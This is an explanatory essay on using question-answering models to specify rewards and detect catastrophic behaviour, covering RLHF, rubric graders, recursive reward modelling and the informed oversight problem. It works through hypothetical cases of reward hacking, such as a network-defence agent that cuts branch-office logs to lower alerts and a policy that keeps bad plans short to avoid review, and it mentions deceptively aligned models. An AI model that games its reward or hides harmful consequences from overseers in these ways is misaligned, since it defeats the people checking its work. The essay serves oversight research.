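# Using question-answering to specify rewards and detect catastrophic behaviour in AI agents

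## What is a question-answerer for in AI oversight?

A question-answerer is a system that takes a question in ordinary language, such as "would this plan harm anyone?", and returns an answer or a probability. AI oversight researchers want to use one for two purposes. Its answers about the consequences of an AI agent's actions could determine how much reward the agent gets during training. They could also reveal whether the trained agent would, in some situation, do something catastrophic, meaning so harmful that even one instance is unacceptable, however good the agent's average performance. For both purposes, the answers must reflect what the agent itself knows about the consequences of its actions.

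### Learning from reward

Machine-learning researchers call a trained model a policy when they think of it as a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as moving a robot's joint, choosing the next word of a reply or running a command on a server. An agent is a policy acting over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the policy's behaviour, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The designers' goals affect this training only through the score.

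It is easy to write down a score for a game of Go, but not for most things people want from a machine, even a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of getting a simulated robot to do one. In the first, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a rather inelegant backflip. In the second, the robot started with random movements, a person repeatedly picked which of two short clips looked closer to a backflip, and a second model learned to predict those picks. The robot trained on the predictions, while the person compared new pairs of clips chosen where the predictions were least certain. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour of the person's time, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

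That gap between one hour and seventy is why the second model exists. It is a reward model: a model that predicts the scores an overseer would give, because the overseer cannot score everything. (The overseer is whoever or whatever judges the policy, which can be a person, a model, or a person with models to help.) Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), set out the method in full, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the central method for finetuning the leading language models of the time. They break it into three steps: collect human feedback, fit a reward model $\hat r$ to it, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

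$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x)\big],$$

the average predicted score of what the policy produces. (In practice there is usually an extra term that keeps the policy close to where it started.) Roboticists still use human comparisons. They also still run into trouble with them: according to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people who compare long tasks must squeeze several judgements into one overall preference, which is hard to give and ambiguous to learn from.

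### The hand in front of the camera

The same OpenAI post reports a failure that has become a standard example. A robot trained to grasp an object learned to hold its empty hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains that the robot moved in a three-dimensional simulator while the evaluator watched a two-dimensional clip. The evaluator approved of the clip, the reward model learned to predict that approval, and the policy learned to do what the reward model scored highly.

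Two different states of the world produced the same picture, and one was easier for the robot to reach. This explains its behaviour without supposing that it wanted to fool anyone. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped because, as Casper and colleagues explain, when the examples lack some of the relevant facts about the world, what the person sees does not determine how desirable an example is.

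OpenAI's researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The fix worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. Casper and colleagues therefore classify the robot hand as a tractable problem. They classify tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time as fundamental problems. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors.

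Barnes and colleagues offer an analogy. If you hire a physicist to answer physics questions and pay them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and incorrect answers. An AI with superhuman knowledge of physics has the same incentive if its reward depends on human evaluation.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither perform them nor understand enough of the data to judge an agent that does. Their examples are economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. Training an agent on eventual outcomes, such as several years of economic growth, would be very slow, so people instead reward something quick to measure, such as user satisfaction. An agent that optimises hard for satisfaction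 ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep supervision accurate as models come to know and do more than their supervisors. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the hope behind much of this work is to use AI to help humans evaluate what AI is doing, for instance when a model has written a whole code base with subtle bugs. A question-answerer could be one form of this help.

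### Defending a network

Network security is a good test case. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) used the job of defending a collection of servers and routers as an example of work too complicated for a person to judge as a whole.

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of defending its computer network. The agent reads the traffic records and settings of several thousand machines and proposes changes, which a small security team approves and scores. One day it proposes a new firewall configuration that blocks an attack now under way. The configuration also stops the machines in one branch office from sending their activity logs to the security team, so an intruder there would go unseen.

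The agent's choice takes this into account, because it has learned from training how log traffic moves through the network, that missing logs mean fewer alerts, and that weeks with few alerts earn high scores. The team, which has several hundred lines of settings to read, sees the attack stop and the alerts fall, and gives the proposal a high score. This is the same problem as the hand in front of the camera, but here nobody knows what equivalent of the white lines would reveal it.

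### What the answers would do

If the team has a truthful question-answerer, they can ask it before scoring the proposal, "After this change, would we still notice an intruder in every office?" The answer is no, because an intruder in the branch office would go unnoticed. The team gives the proposal a low score, and training makes similar proposals rarer. Half of the idea, then, is to ask about the consequences of a behaviour and reward the policy accordingly. Christiano and colleagues had this in mind in 2018. In their own experiments, they trained a model to answer questions directly on toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. For many important applications, though, they expected to learn a reward function from a human with AI assistants and then train a model to maximise it.

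The other half concerns the trained agent as a whole. The team asks, "Is there any situation in which this agent would hand control of the network to an outsider?" A high average reward isn't enough to answer this, because an agent could make good proposals for a million steps of training and still do something disastrous in circumstances that never arose in training. If the answer is yes, the company can keep the agent off the network or continue training it.

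Suppose the truthful question-answerer were replaced by one that understands the network only as well as the security team does. Asked about intruders, it would answer that the team would notice them anywhere in the network. The harmful configuration would then still get its high score, and the team would be more confident in that configuration than before. Asked about handing over control, the question-answerer could flag only dangers the team could have thought of without it. Both uses therefore require answers that reflect what the policy knows.

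Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), admit that the goal of having models honestly tell us everything they know is vague, so they give a more specific requirement. If a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan has particular consequences, it should also tell us what those consequences are. In the network case, the lost logs help explain why the agent prefers this configuration to others that would stop the attack equally well, so an adequate answer has to mention them.

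The policy contains the relevant knowledge, but someone has to train it, or a copy of it, to answer questions. Barnes and Christiano expect that, where no one can check the truth, almost any incentive will favour answers that sound plausible to human supervisors over the model's own best estimate. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes concludes that merely human-like answers probably don't carry enough information to supervise a superhuman model.

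### Where the idea comes from

Much of this goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). An earlier version of the idea appears in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. There the overseers train an agent to take good actions and to answer questions about why it took them, at any level of detail, much as a tax auditor questions a corporation about its expenses. At random intervals they examine the justifications thoroughly, and they punish the agent severely if any seem subversive. The overseers must be able to tell a bad justification from a good one, and they may not be able to if they know less than the agent.

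In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI worked on that difficulty. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. The team looked for rules that would let non-experts get correct and helpful answers from experts, mostly by having two experts argue before a judge. They reasoned that if no such rules worked between humans, training a model with superhuman expertise would probably be difficult too.

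Barnes explained the purpose of a question-answerer in an April 2021 interview with Filan. Christiano's simplified target for alignment techniques, she said, is that we should be able to know everything the model knows. If a model told us all of it, catching treachery would be relatively easy, because we could ask it "are you being deceptive" or whether it was doing something we wouldn't be happy about. Filan summarised this as a way to find out about a bad action so that we can forbid it. Barnes agreed and added that we could also train the model not to intend such actions.

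Barnes described how this might work with two copies of a model. One copy suggests a plan and claims it will have good consequences. The other objects that the real reason for the plan is a further consequence, which would give the model a lot of power. If the second copy can substantiate its objection, the human gives the plan negative feedback. If it can't and the plan otherwise looks good, the plan passes. Barnes also said in the interview that the questions can be about the model itself, such as whether it should be trusted to take some sequence of actions.

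Barnes was more confident that knowing everything the model knows would be sufficient than that it is necessary, and she hoped it wasn't necessary. Still, she found it scary for a model to have an information advantage and withhold much of what it knows.

### Harm the model foresees

Question-answering does not protect against an AI that doesn't know its actions are harmful. Barnes told Filan that if a robot doesn't know what a cliff is, getting it to share what it knows will not stop it from walking off one.

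Barnes and Christiano explicitly limit their focus to harm from misalignment, as opposed to harm from incompetence. In the misaligned case, the model correctly predicts both what a dangerous action will cause and that we won't like it. A supervisor with the same knowledge would therefore also foresee the harm, and could train the model not to make such plans. This argument applies only if the model has that knowledge.

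The lost logs in the branch office are a harm of that sort. But suppose the office also has an old router that crashes whenever it loads a long list of firewall rules, and nothing in the agent's training or records would have revealed this. The change takes the office offline for a day. If asked beforehand about outages, a question-answerer with all of the agent's knowledge would honestly but wrongly have predicted none. The company needs ordinary precautions against accidents like this, such as trying the change on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it.

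The line between the two can be less clear than in the router example. Suppose the agent had the router's manual on file but never consulted it. The outage played no part in its reasons for the proposal, so on the narrow reading (tell us the consequences for which you recommend the plan) it had nothing to disclose. Barnes and Christiano state a broader goal, a mechanism that favours the correct answer whenever the model can efficiently find it. An agent that could have found the warning by opening one file arguably falls under that standard.

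## How would answers be turned into a reward function?

Suppose the security team does have a truthful question-answerer. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each thing the policy does, while the team gets back statements such as "an intruder in the branch office would go unnoticed". Turning these statements into training takes a loop of five steps:

1. The policy looks at a situation $s$ (here, the traffic records and settings) and proposes an action $a$ (a firewall configuration). In longer tasks it acts many times and leaves a trajectory, the record of everything it saw and did.
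2. The overseer puts questions about the proposal or trajectory to the question-answerer.
3. A fixed rule combines the answers into a score $R(s,a)$.
4. A reward model $\hat r$ learns to predict the score. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until $(\hat r(s,a)-R(s,a))^2$ is small on average over the proposals the overseer scored.
5. The policy trains on $\hat r$. It starts to make different proposals, and the overseer asks about a sample of those.

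Steps 4 and 5 are ordinary RLHF. The new parts are the questions and the rule that combines the answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) recommends giving the reward model new feedback throughout training, because in early experiments agents learned to exploit reward models that had stopped receiving it.

### Three ways to combine answers

The team is comparing two proposals for the company's network. Configuration A blocks the attack but stops the branch office from sending its logs. Configuration B disconnects a group of servers, which is less certain to stop the attack and interrupts some people's work, but doesn't affect the logs. The team asks three questions. The weights and answers below are invented, and each answer is the probability of "yes".

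| Question | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this stop the attack? | 5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Can staff keep working normally? | 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Would we still notice an intruder in every office? | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

**One overall question.** The team could skip the table and ask, "Which of these two would we prefer if we understood both?" If the answer is a probability $P$ that we would prefer A, the usual conversion, which RLHF also uses for human comparisons, is

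$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(A)-R(B)=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $P=0.1$ the difference is about $-2.2$, so B scores 2.2 higher than A. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful. The advantage of this method is that nobody has to think of the logs in advance. But the question-answerer must take into account every consequence we would care about and predict how we would weigh them, so its answer depends as much on us as on the network. The team also can't tell from the 0.1 alone what was wrong with A.

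**A weighted list.** Here the score is the weighted average of the answers $p_i$:

$$R_{\text{list}}(a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(a)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A gets 0.785 and B gets 0.770, so training would favour A, even though every answer was truthful and one of them exposed the problem. This result depends on the weights. If the third question had a weight of 3 instead of 2, B would win by 0.786 to 0.718. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in the lists of criteria that people use to train language models, where a response that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. Even so, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), summing or averaging the raw scores is the default.

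A list can also include things to avoid. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each undesirable property that a response lacks. A proposal to change nothing would therefore get some reward for causing no new harm, so the weights on useful work have to be large enough for that work to get more.

**A veto.** Some answers should settle the matter whatever the others are. Let $V$ be the set of veto questions, and let $\tau_j$ be the lowest probability the team will accept on question $j$. Then

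$$R_{\text{veto}}(a)=R_{\text{list}}(a)\prod_{j\in V}\mathbf{1}[p_j(a)\ge\tau_j],$$

where each factor is 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. If the third question is a veto with a threshold of 0.9, A gets 0 and B keeps its 0.770. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models, uses a product of this kind with yes-or-no checks, so that a response that games the other criteria in one of the forbidden ways earns nothing.

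A veto has drawbacks. Every vetoed proposal scores zero, so the policy can't learn that losing one office's logs is better than losing all of them. If all its early proposals are vetoed, it learns nothing. Multiplying by zero also works as a penalty only when scores can't be negative. For very bad outcomes, the threshold has to be extreme. If the team accepts any proposal with at least a 99% chance of causing no disaster, and the agent makes 10,000 proposals that only just pass, the team should expect about 100 disasters. A useful veto therefore needs a question-answerer that can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

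A team could combine the methods, using the overall question for ordinary trade-offs and reserving vetoes for a few outcomes it can name and won't accept.

### Scoring before or after the action

The questions in the table are about the future. The team could instead let the agent install its configuration, wait a week and ask what happened. Let $o$ be an outcome and $U(o)$ a number for how good it is. Scoring afterwards gives the policy $U(o)$ for whatever outcome occurred. Scoring beforehand gives it the forecast average,

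$$R(s,a)=\sum_o P(o\mid s,a)\,U(o),$$

with probabilities from the question-answerer. If those probabilities are right and the team can see the outcome correctly, the two scores agree on average over many attempts.

Scoring a proposal before it is carried out requires forecasts of its results. By Christiano's standard, these forecasts need only be at least as correct as the policy's own implicit beliefs. The advantage of scoring beforehand is that a sensible proposal keeps its good score even if it fails through bad luck.

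Scoring afterwards only requires the question-answerer to work out what happened, but configuration A removes the records anyone would need to do that. A week later, the branch office shows no alerts, whether or not somebody broke in. To answer "Did anyone get in?" well, the question-answerer has to know that a lack of alerts from that office is not evidence of safety. And if the outcome is catastrophic, a low score comes too late to prevent it.

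Leike and colleagues say that agents in the real world need to learn about unsafe states without visiting them. DeepMind (2019) described a way to do this with human feedback. The system generates hypothetical behaviour, a user gives feedback on it, and a reward model learns from the feedback. The agent acts only after the model has learned to predict rewards and recognise unsafe states.

Christiano usually has the beforehand version in mind. In that version, outcomes can still serve as training data for the question-answerer. If it gave a 95% chance that staff could keep working and half the company then lost its email, training on that outcome can correct the forecast without rewarding the policy for results. This only helps with questions whose answers people eventually find out.

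### Christiano's planner and supervisors

Christiano gives a simplified account of how such a reward could produce a well-behaved agent. A planning model proposes actions, and a person evaluates a random sample of its decisions with help from supervisor models. Suppose this works well enough that any action the planner knows we wouldn't like on reflection would predictably get a low reward. Then, as far as the planner can tell, the reward ranks actions by how good they are, and training selects a planner that tries to produce good ones.

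In the simplest version, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same network, and training shapes the network's internal computations to serve both. A person rewards the planner by assessing what its plans would lead to, and the supervisor by assessing how accurate its answers are. The person consults the supervisor for both assessments. The questions can be mundane. For example, if asked what will happen to the temperature in a room if we turn on a machine, the supervisor might answer that there is a 30% chance it falls and a 70% chance it stays the same.

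The supervisor also sees all the data the planner sees. For example, if the planner uses a calculator, both get the result. If using the calculator looks like a bad idea beforehand, the person can give that step a low reward on the supervisor's advice.

The planner might learn to plan years ahead while the supervisor can only follow consequences for a day. In response, Christiano asks what specific mechanism would help the planner do this without also helping the supervisor. If training gives the planner useful heuristics, the supervisor, which learns from the same data, could use those heuristics to understand plans.

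This is a good answer to the claim that the supervisor would lack the ability, but it doesn't show that the supervisor would use the ability when it answers questions. Christiano accepts this, and his research concentrates on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor answers without using that understanding.

He thinks the account is most likely to fail in two ways. The evaluations may give some bad actions high rewards, although the supervisors are there to prevent this. Or training may produce what researchers call a deceptively aligned model, which earns high rewards only as a means to some long-term aim of its own and pursues that aim once it meets situations unlike those in training.

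### Training the assistants first

Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed building the supervisors in stages, a method they called recursive reward modelling. A user trains the first agent, $A_1$, by giving feedback without help. After that, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate the work of agent $A_k$, for example by summarising large amounts of data or solving a smaller problem that the user has split off.

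Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would be too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each task is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant for it with ordinary reward modelling.

The proposal rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to looking for a round trip that visits every point of a graph exactly once. Finding one can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking one is quick. They mention one important exception for question-answering, that judging a bare yes or no may be no easier than producing it. They expect judging to be easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. For example, the answer "no, you wouldn't notice an intruder"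 is much easier to check if the supervisor also points to the line in the configuration that redirects the logs.

Leike and colleagues leave two difficulties open. First, the smaller jobs must cover everything important, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, for example, the novelist can copy one. They suggest having one agent propose the list of jobs and another point out what it omits. Second, mistakes may accumulate, with small errors in $A_{k-1}$ causing larger ones in $A_k$. They argue that if someone could bound this error, one could reason from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction.

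### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind used separate questions to build a reward for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) breaks good behaviour down into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to get the agent to break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies.

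From the first kind of data the researchers trained a rule model, which takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule. They trained it to produce the word "Yes" or "No". This is already a small question-answerer, though it learned from raters' verdicts and so predicts what raters would say. A second model learned a preference score, $R_{pr}$, from the choices between replies. To pick the best of several candidate replies, Sparrow combined the two models:

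$$R=\frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}}+e^{\bar R_{pr}}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The first factor compares the reply's preference score with the average score, $\bar R_{pr}$. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each of the $n$ rules. A single zero probability would make the whole score zero, but a low probability has a much smaller effect. With 23 rules, if a reply certainly follows 22 of them and has only a 1% chance of following the last, the second factor is still 0.82. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used the plain average of the rule scores, which would be 0.96 in this example. They then rescaled it and added it to the preference score, along with rewards for valid and concise replies.

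Even so, the rules made a difference. After training on preferences alone, people liked Sparrow's replies more, but it broke more rules. People who tried to make the finished agent break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When the agent gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

The rules covered things that raters might not otherwise have penalised, such as a claim to have a physical body. But raters could usually judge from the conversation whether the agent had broken a rule, although Glaese and colleagues report that they often lacked the knowledge to tell whether evidence supported a statement. Nobody asked what would happen if a user acted on the agent's reply.

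### Rubrics and model graders

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers used language models to answer the questions. In this work, a rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a response, often specific to each prompt. A language model instructed to grade, called a judge, reads the response and applies the rubric.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones. Larger OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 items, and had access to a reference answer for each prompt. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers skipped step 4 of the loop because GPT-4o-mini was cheap enough that they didn't need a reward model to stand in for it.

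They compared two ways to get from rubric to reward. In "explicit aggregation" the judge checks each item separately, and the score is the weighted list from above, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In "implicit aggregation" the judge reads the whole rubric $D$ along with the prompt $x$ and response $y$ and gives a single rating from 1 to 10:

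$$R(x,y)=f_\phi(x,y,D).$$

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, to avoid correcting the acidosis too fast. The rubric's items include the formula, the safe dose and the reason for a partial dose. Under the explicit weights, a response that calculated 780 units and recommended the full dose could still score between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1, depending on how strictly the judge read the item about showing the calculation. So a real rubric allows the same trade-off that let configuration A win.

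Implicit aggregation did best overall. It improved on a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and that test, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

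A further experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts helps show where the improvement comes from:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

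Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses grading against a reference answer, but the gap between 32.0% and 31.7% is too small to support that. The table does support the claim that rubrics work better when their writer has seen a good answer. The judge then needs less expertise. For example, it needs no medical knowledge to check whether a response recommends 150 units, because the rubric already contains that knowledge.

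The researchers found that removing all the pitfall items left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that models write poor pitfall items because writing good ones requires anticipating how the policy will go wrong. Writing good veto questions requires the same foresight.

A laboratory can write one specification of how its model should behave and have a grader apply it to every response, instead of writing a new rubric for each prompt. The formula for implicit aggregation still applies, with the specification as $D$. Sparrow's rules were an early specification of this kind. Gunjal and colleagues tried a crude version, a fixed list of generic criteria such as conciseness and correctness. It did worse than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed each prompt's specific requirements. This result is stronger evidence against short generic lists than against long, detailed specifications.

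Model graders are cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, in which grading cost roughly $12 for 50 steps. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Rubrics are also useful when answers can be checked exactly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

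*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubric rewards to agents that use software tools. Its graders check particular parts of a trajectory, such as which tool the agent chose, what inputs it gave the tool and what it finally told the user. A weighted average combines the results. A grader of this sort could check whether the network agent had edited any logging settings. It would be harder to judge whether an intruder in the branch office would then go unnoticed, because that depends on how log traffic moves through the network, and the trajectory may not contain that information. The medical judge could rely on a reference answer for what it didn't know, but the security team has no reference answer to provide.

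## Why does a reward built on weaker answers go wrong?

With no reference answer, the security team can only estimate how good a proposal is, and training favours whatever raises the estimate. This works if better proposals get higher estimates. But if the policy has information about a proposal that the team lacks, the highest-scoring proposal may be a bad one, even judged by the policy's own information.

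Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, which is how an overseer can learn everything the policy knows that bears on whether its action is good. His example is similar to the branch office. If a person rewards an AI whenever the person seems not to have been attacked, training may favour breaking the tools that would have detected an attack. Taylor et al. (2016) include the problem among eight research topics but put it slightly differently, asking how to train a system so that its actions help an intelligent overseer assess it accurately.

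### When is a score good enough?

Write $U(a)$ for how good an action really is, $R(a)$ for the overseer's score, and $K$ for everything the policy knows. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid K]=\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid K]+\mathbb{E}[R(a)-U(a)\mid K].$$

This holds for any overseer, since $U(a)$ cancels on the right. It splits the policy's expected reward into the policy's estimate of how good the action is and its estimate of how much the overseer will overrate it. Training rewards both parts equally.

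If overrated proposals share a recognisable feature, training makes proposals with that feature more common. As with the robot's empty hand, this does not require any intent to deceive.

Jessica Taylor, under the username jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, summarises the condition under which the problem disappears. The score must be an efficient estimate of the action's value relative to the policy. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, explains the term: someone's estimates are efficient relative to you if you can't predict in which direction they will be wrong. The article compares this to share prices. The price of a heavily traded company can be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which way it will move over the next month. In the equation, efficiency means that the second term is zero for every action, so the policy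 can raise its expected reward only by choosing better actions. (It would be enough for the second term to be the same for every action, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change which one is highest.)

The same overseer can meet the condition relative to one policy and fail it relative to another. Suppose the team overrates firewall changes that happen to cut off logs. A policy that has not yet learned that log settings are connected to alerts can't predict this error. After another month of training, it may be able to predict the error, even though the team is no worse at its job than before.

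### A string that passes every test

jessicat gives an example that uses a one-way function, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. A computer can run it forwards almost instantly. Nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards, from the string to the input.

Suppose the overseer wants a random string that wasn't made by putting 111 in front of a short input $x$ and hashing the result. An honest policy flips a coin 256 times, but a dishonest one can use the forbidden method with a random $x$ and get a string that looks just as random and passes any statistical test the overseer can run. If $x$ has at most 100 bits, fewer than one in $2^{150}$ of all possible strings are of the forbidden kind. An overseer with no other evidence will therefore reasonably conclude that the string is almost certainly fine, even though the policy has the $x$ that shows it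 isn't.

A smarter overseer does no better here unless it is smart enough to invert the function, because it lacks $x$, which the policy had before the string existed. jessicat describes the same difficulty with pictures of cats, some of which contain hidden messages. An overseer who can't tell which pictures contain messages has to give them all the same score.

In another version of the hash example, the overseer wants a string made from 111 and some $x$. This version is easy to fix because the policy can provide $x$ for the overseer to hash. A comment on the Arbital copy of *Informed oversight* explains that there is a short proof that the answer is good in this version, and it is easy to give the policy an incentive to reveal it, whereas for the random string there is only a short proof that an answer is bad. Realistic cases have arguments on both sides, so the commenter asks how an overseer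 can elicit the negative ones. For configuration A, the negative argument is a single line that redirects the branch office's logs, and the policy gains nothing by pointing to it.

### One bad plan in a hundred

An overseer can have perfectly accurate beliefs about plans in general and still reward the wrong ones. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an ordinary plan for the network is worth 10. The team also sees some impressive-looking plans. Of those that people have written in the past, 99 in 100 were worth 12 and 1 in 100 was worth −100, and the team can't tell which is which. A calibrated overseer gives every impressive plan the average,

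$$0.99\times 12+0.01\times(-100)=10.88,$$

and so prefers it to an ordinary plan. This is the right choice as long as only 1% are bad. But the 1% is a fact about the people who used to write the plans. If a share $q$ of the policy's impressive plans are bad, they are worth $12-112q$ on average, which is less than 10 once $q$ exceeds about 1.8%. The score stays the same.

| Share of the policy's impressive plans that are bad | Score | Average worth |
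|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.88 | 10.88 |
| 1.8% | 10.88 | 9.98 |
| 5% | 10.88 | 6.40 |
| 20% | 10.88 | −10.40 |
| 100% | 10.88 | −100.00 |

The share can rise because bad impressive plans get the same score as good ones and may be easier to make. Suppose the policy succeeds one time in 20 when it aims for a plan that is as good as it looks, and one time in four when it aims for one that only looks good. When it fails, it produces an ordinary plan. The first approach gets an average score of $0.05\times10.88+0.95\times10=10.04$, and the second gets $0.25\times10.88+0.75\times10=10.22$. Training therefore favours the second, although its average true value is −17.5, compared with 10.1 for the first.

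*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do alignment research. It argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that many of these mistakes will not resemble human ones. If so, a 1% rate learned from human-written plans would be a poor guide from the start.

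The team can revise its 1% estimate if it finds out how the plans turned out. Once it believes that 5% are bad, it scores impressive plans at 6.4 and the policy goes back to choosing ordinary ones. But if nobody notices the harm, the team may record the plan as a success and become more confident in plans like it.

### A small chance of getting caught

Now suppose that each bad plan has a probability $d$ of being detected, that the policy can't tell which ones the team will catch, and that a detected plan scores −100. The average score for a bad plan is then

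$$(1-d)\times10.88+d\times(-100)=10.88-110.88\,d,$$

which is below 10 when $d$ is more than about 0.8%. A team that catches one bad plan in 100 and misses the other 99 has therefore made bad plans a losing choice. If the policy can produce good impressive plans just as easily, any chance of detection is enough to favour those, because they always get 10.88.

The same 1% detection rate is useless if the policy can predict which plans the team will catch. Suppose the team thoroughly examines only proposals that change more than 500 lines, and one bad plan in 100 is that long. At first the team catches 1% of the bad plans, but the policy can learn to keep its bad plans short, and then the team catches none. The team would do better to pick one proposal in 100 at random and test it by simulating a break-in at every office on a copy of the network.

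So average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an overseer is good enough. Random errors make training slower and noisier but tend to cancel out over many proposals. Predictable errors don't, because the policy can learn to make proposals that benefit from them.

Still, efficiency is a stricter condition than this example needs. When the team catches 1% of bad plans, it gives bad plans an average score of 9.77, although they are worth −100. The policy could easily predict this error, but the error does no harm because it is too small to make a bad plan score higher than an ordinary one. Whether the error is small enough depends on the stakes. If successful impressive plans were worth 60 instead of 12, a calibrated overseer would score impressive plans at 58.4, and the team would need to catch about 31% of the bad ones for ordinary plans to score higher on average.

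Another option, which William Saunders proposes in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is to make the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's view that a punishment must be larger when it is less certain. He applies this to an example from Christiano, in which an agent must write an original critical analysis using a library that is too large for the overseer to read. If the library has 10,000 books, the agent copies from one of them and the overseer opens ten at random, the chance of catching the agent is one in 1,000. If the best possible essay earns a reward of 10, a penalty of 10,000 makes the average reward for copying negative.

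Saunders points out that an agent that might plagiarise by accident would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, because fewer books could turn out to resemble its essay. It would also favour actions that would be harder to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Saunders also notes that the overseer needs to know the probability of detection, or at least a lower bound for it, and needs a method that sometimes detects each forbidden action.

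Reinforcement learning also has a practical problem, because a policy learns about penalties by receiving them. If each copied essay had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being penalised, an agent that wrote 10,000 of them would get about ten penalties, which may be enough to change its behaviour. In the hash example, an overseer who tried to catch the policy by guessing the 100 digits of $x$ would never impose a penalty in any training run, so the size of the penalty would make no difference.

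### Isn't judging easier than doing?

Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging is often easier than doing, and Jan Leike defends this assumption with examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Spectators who couldn't compete can see which athlete is winning, and shoppers who couldn't build a smartphone can tell which one they prefer. Confirming a bug is much easier than finding it if someone points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. He acknowledges exceptions, including some from cryptography. For example, signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. But he claims that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

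These examples show that people can often judge work they couldn't have done, but not that they can judge it well enough for their judgments to be used as a reward. In a sports match, the score settles who won, so spectators can't be missing any fact that would change the result. A shopper can compare two phones' screens, but can't so easily tell whether either phone secretly passes on its location. If manufacturers made money from the location data and shoppers chose by the screen, we'd expect phones to have excellent screens and leak data.

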